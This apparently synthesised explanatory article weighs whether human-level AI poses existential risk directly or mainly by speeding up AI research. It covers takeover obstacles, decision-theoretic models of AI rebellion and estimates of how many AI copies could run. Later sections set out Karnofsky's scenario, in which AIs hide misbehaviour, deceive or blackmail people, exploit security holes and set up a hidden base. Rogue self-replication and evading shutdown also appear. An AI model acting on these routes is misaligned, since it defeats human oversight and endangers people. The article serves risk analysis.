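# Does human-level AI pose an existential risk of its own, or only by helping to build more advanced AI?

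## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI safety researchers believe AI poses such a risk, but they disagree about how capable it would have to be. On one view, human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as a skilled person, could not take over the world or wipe out humanity, and its main danger is that it would help to build AI that could. Others think human-level AI would pose an existential risk itself, because there could be so many of these systems, people could use them to do terrible things, or humanity could slowly lose control of its affairs to them.

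The claim that the danger lies mainly in building better AI has no canonical text. Its parts turn up in different authors, and together they make a short argument:

1. Human-level AI lacks the means to take over the world or to cause human extinction.
2. Human-level AI can speed up AI research.
3. Faster AI research leads to systems that do have those means.
4. So nearly all the existential risk from human-level AI runs through AI development.

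Premise 1 is too narrow to support the conclusion. Even if human-level AI couldn't take over by itself, it might help a small group of people kill billions, or become so entangled in government and the economy that people could never regain control of decisions. The conclusion follows only if human-level AI poses no existential risk in these ways either.

Premise 3 also leaves out why an advanced AI with the means to take over, or somebody directing it, would use them. The argument needs a reason, and the usual one is misalignment, which means that an AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without any malice.

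The middle of the argument relies on AI research automation, which means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. If each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, the result may be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at a growing pace. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), such a loop would produce highly capable or superhuman systems extremely fast, and automation could weaken human oversight just as those systems arrived. The speed matters because people might well build such systems eventually without any help, but human-level AI would make them arrive earlier and leave less time to prepare.

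### Which humans?

Human-level AI here means AI that can do roughly the mental work a skilled person can do from a computer, without far exceeding the best people across the board. Most authors write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, and they compare it with different humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and expressly excludes the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults.

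Other definitions set a much higher bar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one term for systems that do most professions at least as well as a typical human, and another for systems that match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. OpenAI's definition refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that "humans" in such a phrase could mean the best human, a random one or an average. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) similarly asks which humans are meant, and at which capabilities.

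The answer affects how plausible premise 1 is. An AI with the abilities of one average office worker is not obviously more likely to conquer the world than the office worker is. But no human is both as good as the best virologist and as good as the best hacker, so the comparison with the office worker gives no reassurance about an AI that is. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why no human has ever taken over the world. It identifies many obstacles, but suggests that even the ability of very intelligent people might be enough to find ways around them, and that the danger would probably rise steeply above that level. Genewein and colleagues remark that a system that was only at expert level, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, so the same system could count as human-level in one paper and superintelligent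 in another.

"Human-level" could also describe a whole workforce of AI copies, meaning instances of the same trained model running at once. In the replies to *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, another LessWrong post, one commenter objects that a mass of very fast, perfectly coordinated copies is a superintelligence. That may be right, but using it as a definition would make premise 1 true by wording alone. It is better to call a population of copies human-level as long as each copy is, and to leave open whether hundreds of millions of them could overpower humanity through their numbers alone.

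Real systems perform unevenly against all of these standards. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten areas of human cognition, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point and is at best a sociological comparison.

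The argument can still be made, though less neatly. Premise 1 requires that AI lack certain abilities, and premise 2 requires that it have certain others. A system that was excellent at machine-learning research but poor at everything a takeover demands would fit the claim exactly. However, one that could design pathogens very well might refute the claim even if it were mediocre at research, whatever its average score.

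Some researchers think human-level AI has already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models have general intelligence in the sense that individual people have it. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, quotes Chen's complaint that the debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence.

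Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. This is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, which he and Vincent Müller repeat in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of their expert survey from the 2010s. A program that excels in only one domain, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo, does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to outperform at least tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

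### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control over its future. A takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the world against humanity's will, whether or not anyone dies. Disempowerment happens when humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. A takeover that humanity survives results in disempowerment, but disempowerment could also happen without a takeover.

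Each outcome requires different means, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one is not evidence for another. Extinction is the hardest to cause because people live scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. A process that wrecked every government and power grid would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors, and a disaster that killed billions would fall short of extinction. A collapse of civilisation counts as existential only if the survivors could never rebuild enough for a viable future.

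Disempowerment doesn't require any deaths, but it must be permanent, meaning that people lose both their influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic way of getting it back. Sienicki and Sienicki outline how this could happen through delegation, with institutions handing one decision after another to AI, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody can reverse the arrangement.

Human-level AI could therefore lack the means to cause human extinction but have the means to rule over people. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that such an AI would not last long if it killed everyone, since it would have to keep the electricity on and repair its own broken hard drives. This gives an AI with long-term plans a reason not to kill everyone, but no reason to avoid ruling over the people who do the repairs.

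### Suppose progress stopped

Direct risk is the existential risk that human-level AI would pose even if AI progress stopped permanently at that level. Risk through AI development is the existential risk that arises because human-level AI helps to create more advanced AI.

The useful version of the claim holds the capability of the best AI systems fixed while the rest of the world carries on. Companies would keep building data centres, running more copies of the systems and connecting them to more of the economy. Prices would keep falling too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if recent trends in hardware and efficiency hold, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost roughly $15,000 in eight years. They expect cheap automated thinking to transform industry even without further breakthroughs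 in the most advanced AI.

The direct risk from human-level AI also depends on how long the human-level period lasts. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, and step risks, which spike at a transition. McAleese's example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence. AI that stayed at human level forever would pose a state risk. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1% a year, the risk would be 0.5% over five years and about 9.5% over a century. In this respect the thought experiment makes the claim harder to defend, because it gives direct risk generations to accumulate. The real human-level period may be short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* that progress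 will not stop at human level.

The claim has a strong and a weak version. Let D be the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century if progress stops at human level, and T the probability if development continues. On the strong version, D is zero or too small to matter. On the weak version, D is much smaller than T − D, the risk added by further development. If D were 2% and T were 30%, the strong version would be false and the weak one true.

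The strong version is false if there is even one workable route to catastrophe at human level with any real chance of occurring. The weak version is much harder to refute, because that requires showing that the direct routes are likely enough to rival the development route. But the direct risk could be serious even if the weak version is true. The weak version would hold if D were 5% and T were 80%, and a 5% chance of permanent catastrophe would still be among the gravest problems in the world.

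Estimates of D easily leave out a part. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk in a way that carries over directly:

D = P(C) × (1 − Q) + G

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent outcome once C has happened. G is the probability of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment, so anyone who considers only wars and plagues is implicitly treating G as zero.

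### Who argues what

People who accept the claim, or much of it, disagree widely about how alarmed to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is very alarmed. In his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he expects AI short of superintelligence to cause many problems that "we can probably muddle through". If anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, he thinks, everyone probably dies. He holds the weak version of the claim and wants the world to coordinate against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) ranks the risks similarly. It says AGI "poses significant risks" but uses "irreversible" only for the threat from misaligned superintelligence, and it considers halting AI progress for decades.

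McAleese also placed the risk in superintelligence, though his reasoning is less clear-cut. He thought a dangerous AI might need abilities such as carrying out complex long-term plans and inventing powerful technologies, but he credited humans with these abilities too. On that list alone, human-level AI might be dangerous.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are right, AI looks controllable with tools that engineers already know, such as audits and limits on access. Their view supports premise 1 but counts against the rest of the argument, because they expect AI research to be automated gradually and think AI's risks come mainly from how people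 deploy it.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers. Most saw serious risk in automating AI research, and many called it the main driver of AI risk. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although a larger group, most of them academics, had little concern about it. In 18 of the transcripts, participants described automated AI research as amplifying all the other risks of AI. If that is right, the two kinds of risk do not simply add up, since faster development would also make misuse and accidents worse.

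*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* guesses that a roughly human-level system could kill everyone before it became profoundly superintelligent, provided it seized its own servers and ran many fast copies of itself. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the idea that catastrophe requires superintelligence, since a system can occupy a consequential role without outperforming people at everything. But they add that this does not show that moderately capable AI could cause an existential outcome. Showing that requires tracing a credible route to a particular permanent outcome and explaining why safeguards and recovery would fail along the way.

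## Why would human-level AI be unable to take over?

No human has taken over the world, though many have tried. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* considers whether the reasons for this would also apply to an AI that understood the world and planned about as well as a person.

People don't take over the world partly because of their motives. Most don't want to rule it, because they think others should have a say or prefer a quiet life, and the few who do want to rule it find relentless ambition exhausting. An AI might be just as unambitious, but a case for premise 1 can't assume that, and there is no particular reason to expect software to get tired. So the comparison with humans assumes that the AI has a goal of its own, traditionally making paperclips, and focuses on what would get in its way.

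### What stops ambitious people

The most obvious obstacle is a lack of skill and resources. Even very clever and ruthless people usually get no further than running a company or a country. One commenter on the post cites Vladimir Putin as an example, and guesses that if history restarted a hundred times from Putin's thirtieth year, he might reach the top only once. Another points out that Putin rose through a state that other people had spent centuries building. No position of world dictator exists, so anyone who wanted to rule the world would have to create it. An AI would have the same problem and would probably start with less, since it has no citizenship, property or allies. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that even a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would let an AI build an army before governments noticed.

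Intelligence may also matter less than it seems to. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American's power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. Clever people also don't dominate within a society. By Grace's rough figures, someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

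This is good evidence against one AI out-inventing civilisation, but weaker evidence against many AIs doing so, because Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing existing human knowledge and at coordinating with each other.

Competition also limits how much power people can gain. Many people pursue each opportunity, so nobody wins enough of them in a row to pull decisively ahead. A human-level AI could start an online business, but so could everyone else, including the owners of similar AIs. People who do gain a lead need helpers, who take a share, and they provoke opponents, who tax them or unite against them. An AI with no special advantage over its rivals would face the same limits.

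However, an AI's helpers could be its own copies. Dictators have to worry that their soldiers will steal, defect or mount a coup. Another commenter notes that an army of perfectly loyal robots would do none of these things, so an AI with loyal copies would escape one of the main checks on human rulers.

The consequences of failure are harder to compare. A person who fails may end up in prison or dead. An AI that fails will probably be deleted, and deleting files is far easier than killing a person. This holds only while the developers control every copy. An AI that had copied itself onto computers they couldn't find would be harder to get rid of than any human being. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* therefore concludes that such an AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual human, depending on circumstances, and that a small change in those circumstances could allow an otherwise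 contained AI to escape.

### A thousand small obstacles

The commenter who brought up Putin suggests that no single obstacle needs to be very hard. Suppose a takeover has to get past a thousand obstacles, and each has a 1% chance of stopping it. The attempt succeeds only if it survives them all:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%

If a thousand AIs each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

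1 − (1 − 0.000043)^1000 ≈ 0.042, or about 4%

The result depends heavily on the number of obstacles to world domination, which nobody has counted, and on the chance that each one stops the AI. With a hundred obstacles instead of a thousand, a single attempt would succeed 37% of the time. With a thousand obstacles that each had a 0.5% chance of stopping the AI instead of 1%, the success rate would be 0.7%, about 150 times the original estimate. Because a modest improvement at every step greatly raises the overall chance of success, the calculation supports premise 1 only for AI that is no better than people at getting past obstacles.

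The calculation also assumes that the obstacles are independent, and they probably aren't. An AI that is good at deceiving its developers is probably good at deceiving banks and police forces too, and a world with careless AI companies may well have careless governments. Suppose an AI is in a favourable position 10% of the time, where each obstacle has a 0.1% chance of stopping it, and that the rest of the time each has a 1.1% chance. The average is still 1%. But in the favourable position the AI succeeds about 37% of the time, so its overall chance is about 3.7% rather than 0.004%.

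Correlation between the attempts, however, lowers the chance that any of them succeeds. If a thousand copies of one model all try the same plan and would fail at the same point, a thousand attempts have no better chance of success than one. The table gives the results for several assumptions.

| Assumption | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent obstacles at 1%, independent attempts | 0.004% | 4% |
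| Independent obstacles at 0.5%, independent attempts | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| Independent obstacles at 1%, all attempts succeed or fail together | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 10% chance of a favourable position, separately for each AI | 3.7% | almost 100% |
| 10% chance of a favourable position, shared by all the AIs | 3.7% | 11% |

The calculation makes a decent case that one AI of ordinary human ability would fail to take over. It makes a much weaker case that a thousand would fail, and a weaker one still if they pool their efforts instead of making separate attempts.

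Successive takeover attempts are also correlated in a way that helps humanity, because people learn from failures. A botched attempt would probably lead to tighter security and more monitoring, making the next one harder. This would be especially helpful if AI progress had stopped, since defenses would improve while AIs' abilities stayed the same.

### Rivals, and the need to be good at everything

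An AI's chance of gaining control depends on how its abilities compare with everyone else's. A hacker who would have been unstoppable in 1995 would have little advantage if every bank had equally good AI looking for holes in its software. Grace similarly argues that human capability keeps rising as people acquire better tools. An AI agent that wants power would face people using AI of about the same quality.

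If this is right, human-level AI becomes dangerous when one group's AI gets far ahead of the rest, and a general rise in AI ability matters much less. This seems to be the strongest argument for premise 1, since it doesn't depend on guesses about how many obstacles there are. But it requires the rival AIs to be on humanity's side, or at least not on the side of the AI attempting the takeover. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, notes that copies of the same model are very likely to share any misalignment, and that different companies' models may share it too if the companies use similar training methods. If the AIs guarding the banks had the same hidden aims as the AI attacking them, the defence would fail all at once.

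Rivalry between AIs might not leave people in charge either. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models people who can move between competing AIs more powerful than humans. An AI that steals too much drives people away and loses future income, so it takes only part of what they make. People in that position would survive, but they might not decide their own future.

Another argument compares AI development to shooting at two targets. The first is AIs whose goals are compatible with human survival and freedom, and the second is AIs able to conquer the planet. People worried about AI often stress how small the first target is, but the second is small too, since none of the eight billion people alive could conquer the planet. Disaster requires AI to hit the second target before the first.

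The second target is supposed to be small because conquering the world requires many different skills. An AI would have to be close to the best, among humans and AIs, at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering, inventing weapons, running large organisations and probably other things. Suppose there are eight such skills and a takeover requires being in the top 0.1% at each. The chance that a given agent qualified would be 0.001^8, or one in a trillion trillion, if the skills were unrelated, but one in a thousand if they all depended on one underlying ability.

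For people, the truth is somewhere in between, and closer to the first figure than one might think, because nobody has time to become both a top virologist and a top general. For AI, it may be much closer to the second. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. Companies will also deliberately train AI in many of the skills on the list, since running a multinational corporation requires most of them.

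Defenders of the bullseye argument reply that specialists would still beat a generalist. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner, and an AI that tried to do everything might similarly lose to specialised systems. Even if so, the specialised systems could be the danger, particularly if one AI could direct them all. The argument also assumes that a takeover requires excellence in every field, when a large enough advantage in one might make up for mediocrity in others. The bullseye argument adds much less to the case for premise 1 than the argument about rivals does.

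### Would it be worth trying?

Suppose a human-level AI had some chance of taking over, but not a good one. It might decide not to try. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what it would take for an AI to attempt a takeover rationally. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must care about outcomes far enough in the future for power to be useful. Its incentives must also favour takeover over the best alternative. Treating the incentives as numbers gives a rough rule, on which the AI should attempt a takeover if

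p × (V − K) + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and V is the value it places on the world it would control. K is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. F is the value it places on a failed attempt, and B is the value of its best option without a takeover. The same rule applies to crime. Carlsmith's 2025 example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live on the run. Whether she tries depends on the money, how much she likes her job, and how much she minds stealing.

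In classic arguments about superintelligence, most of these terms drop out. If takeover is almost certain to succeed, F hardly matters. If there are many ways to do it, the AI can pick one it has no objection to, so K hardly matters either. That leaves only whether V is greater than B, and a bit more power helps with almost any goal. In a well-known example from Nick Bostrom, an AI that only wants to make one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. But if the attempt had even a 1% chance of failing and getting the paperclip destroyed, not trying would look much better.

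Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, illustrates how much the prediction that an AI would rebel depends on assuming it would succeed. In the model, an AI earns a reward r at each step, and humans have some probability of shutting it down at each step. The AI can instead seize control at a one-off cost C, which always works and ends the threat of shutdown. Suppose the AI values a reward 1% less for each step it is delayed and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Cooperating is then worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the AI rebels unless C is more than about 49r.

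Suppose instead that the attempt succeeds with probability p, and that failure means shutdown. Rebelling is then worth 99pr − C, and even if C is zero, the AI needs about a 51% chance of success for rebelling to be the better choice. A 4% chance would not be enough, let alone 0.004%. But the threshold is lower if the AI expects to do badly under human control, for example because it thinks its developers will soon replace it. If it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step, cooperating would be worth only about 2r, and about a 2% chance of success would be enough.

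Saklakov's AI gains only security from rebelling, since its reward per step stays the same. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would behave very differently. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its average payoff, and it values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, it will rebel unless offered more than half the universe. Similarly, an AI with a 0.004% chance would want more than 0.004% of the universe, which is vastly more than the Earth.

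A low chance of success isn't enough to deter every AI. Most people avoid such gambles because a second billion dollars matters less to them than the first. Forethought proposes training AI to be similarly risk-averse. In its main example, the value of wealth to the AI levels off very quickly, and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that humans would honour a promise to pay it. Promising it about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. This fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of getting paid, but a human-level AI on its own shouldn't be.

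In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between a certain payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, although Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and Opus 5.5 much more so. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI would find a takeover too risky to attempt. But the bets were hypothetical and at even odds, which is very different from a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict what AI agents do when the stakes are real.

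An AI that attempted a takeover with a 0.004% chance of success would almost certainly fail, so its incentives add little to premise 1 when there is only one AI. Incentives matter more when there are many AIs, because they affect how many would try. If one in a thousand misaligned AIs thought an attempt worthwhile, the 4% in the obstacle calculation would fall back to about 0.004%.

Matthew Barnett, replying to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, thinks that even powerful AIs would usually do better by compromising than by fighting. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy a huge number of them. If it started a war instead, it might lose, and other AIs would have reasons to join the fight against it. Another commenter objected that a takeover needn't be violent or illegal, since AIs could win people over with propaganda or lobby for laws that suited them.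 Barnett conceded that his argument doesn't cover people handing over control voluntarily.

Trade also remains attractive only while the AI gets something from it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), this depends on how productive the AI would be without people. Suppose AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive. People then need only a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, which leaves three quarters for the AI. If the AI could take everything but would lose half its productivity without human workers and infrastructure, it does better by trading. If it would lose only a tenth, it does better by taking everything, unless people can make the conflict damaging enough. A human-level AI that works from a computer would presumably do better by trading, because it relies on people to run the power stations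 and replace the hardware.

A human-level AI may still have trouble making a deal. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an AI that could try to seize power but couldn't be sure of succeeding might cooperate if offered a deal. But if the AI raises the subject itself, it reveals that it has been thinking about rebellion, which gives its developers a strong reason to switch it off. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests telling every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that negotiating doesn't reveal whether it is.

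## Could large numbers make up for merely human ability?

The comparison with ambitious people works for one AI or a few. But trained models are easy to copy, and companies would want to run as many human-level AIs as their computers could hold. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, builds on this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AIs have roughly human abilities and cooperate, for whatever reason, to overthrow humanity. He concludes that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

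Karnofsky compares the AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would have good reason to worry about such people, and equally good reason to worry about a population of AIs without bodies.

### Counting the copies

Training an AI model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that had just trained the first human-level AI would therefore have enough computers to run a great many copies straight away. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power it would take to build AI that could do people's intellectual work. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, that this happens around 2036, and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second.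 Then:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

10^16 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8 years of running time

The computing power used to train a human-level AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. If the copies ran nonstop, 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

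Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training run, there would be 30 million copies. But Karnofsky treats the initial population as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had, which might bring their number into the billions. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, discuss this with him as an "AI population explosion".

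Training runs are still far smaller than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is a two-thousandth of his figure, and would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year at 10^14 operations per second each.

Today's models are probably cheaper to run than he assumed, though. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. It also estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy would need to produce about 8 tokens a second to keep up. Taking 300 billion operations per token:

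8.3 × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 2.5 × 10^12 operations per second

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (2.5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^14 seconds ≈ 6 million years of running time

This is probably too generous, because GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person for the same work. On software tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, Grok 4's training run would be worth about 200,000 to 2 million copies for a year. *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a similar estimate for an older model: the computers that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing ten words a second.

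Karnofsky's method currently gives an estimate of hundreds of thousands or a few million copies. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and if that continued they would reach 10^30 operations around 2030.

The chips in a company's data centres are a better guide to how many AI workers it could run than any single training run. Epoch's 2025 estimate, based on the chips OpenAI used to run its models, was about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. AI chips need a special kind of memory that is in short supply, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used the memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips could be made worldwide. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the strongest models. Running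 nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, matching the hours of 8 billion employees.

One company would control only some of these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A company with a tenth of the world's supply could run roughly 3 to 17 million agents on the strongest models.

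| Estimate | Computing power | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | One training run of 10^30 operations | 300 million copies for a year |
| Karnofsky's method and running cost, with Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10^26 operations | 160,000 copies for a year |
| Karnofsky's method, with GPT-5's running cost | 5 × 10^26 operations | 200,000 to 6 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2025 | Chips that OpenAI used to run models | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
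| Li and Bye, strongest models | All AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 33 to 171 million agents at once |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model | All AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 1.9 billion agents at once |

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects fewer copies than Karnofsky does, but much faster ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ten million copies at 30 times human speed would do as much thinking as Karnofsky's 300 million. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to.

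However, each of Amodei's geniuses is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power, but it describes them as superintelligent. We can't infer much from either scenario about AIs that are only as good as ordinary professionals.

The most important assumption in all these estimates is how much computing a copy needs to match a person. Changing it can change the estimated number of workers by a factor of 800. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 amounted to 80 million workers. If METR's software tasks are a better guide, it amounted to 2.4 to 24 million. If a copy needs as much computing power as a human brain, which Epoch puts at 10^15 operations per second, it amounted to about 100,000.

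A copy might also be unable to do a whole job at any price. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

These uncertainties matter less than they seem to, because the capacity to run AIs is growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is rising. If that rate continued, an estimate a thousand times too high today would become accurate in four to five years. Halting AI progress at human level wouldn't necessarily stop this growth, since companies could keep building data centres. It seems likely that human-level AIs would eventually number in the hundreds of millions.

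### How the copies could gain power

People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's scenario is mostly about how AIs could get beyond people's reach. He expects people to do much of this work for the AIs. Companies would use AIs throughout the economy because it was profitable, and AIs might come to advise on major decisions and operate vehicles, robots and military drones. The AIs would mostly behave well while they waited for an opportunity, much as a population that hates its government rarely attacks it until an uprising has a real chance. Developers would catch a few AIs stealing or lying, but the world would keep using AI.

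The AIs would then need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. They might recruit people by deceiving them, blackmailing them, or sincerely promising to treat them well after the takeover. These people could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the operation would look like an ordinary business to the authorities. Or the AIs could exploit security holes in a company's computers and appear to be doing their jobs while they worked on something else. If they already operated enough military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

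A headquarters could grow by making money and buying more computers and factories. The AIs there could develop weapons, build robots and break into other computer systems. Karnofsky thinks they might soon be able to do enough damage to make governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries can today. When the AIs at the headquarters acted, AIs elsewhere could join them, leaving people with few working servers or robots of their own.

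Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce wouldn't necessarily be safer. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, there would be plenty of spare computers, and a single escaped AI could hack into some of them, copy itself, and use the earnings to rent more. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In the 2023 interview, he listed better information security, to stop people from stealing AI systems, among four priorities for dealing with AI.

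Most of these steps have human precedents. Criminals rent servers under false names, and spies blackmail officials. But Karnofsky gives only general reasons to think that AIs could secure a headquarters before anyone noticed, namely the wide choice of methods and the poor state of computer security. He calls the scenario speculative and says that his concern doesn't depend on any particular version of it.

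Researchers have studied part of this step as "rogue replication". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for AI agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population. Once the agents spread across many organisations' computers, nobody has the authority to shut them all down.

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down rogue AIs running in hidden clusters. It still chose to focus on testing more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations, instead of setting a threshold for this danger.

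AI has since become much better at making copies of itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes language models that broke into computers in different places and copied themselves from one to the next. It also warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such programs on purpose. In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, Vermes quotes METR's 2026 expectation that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months.

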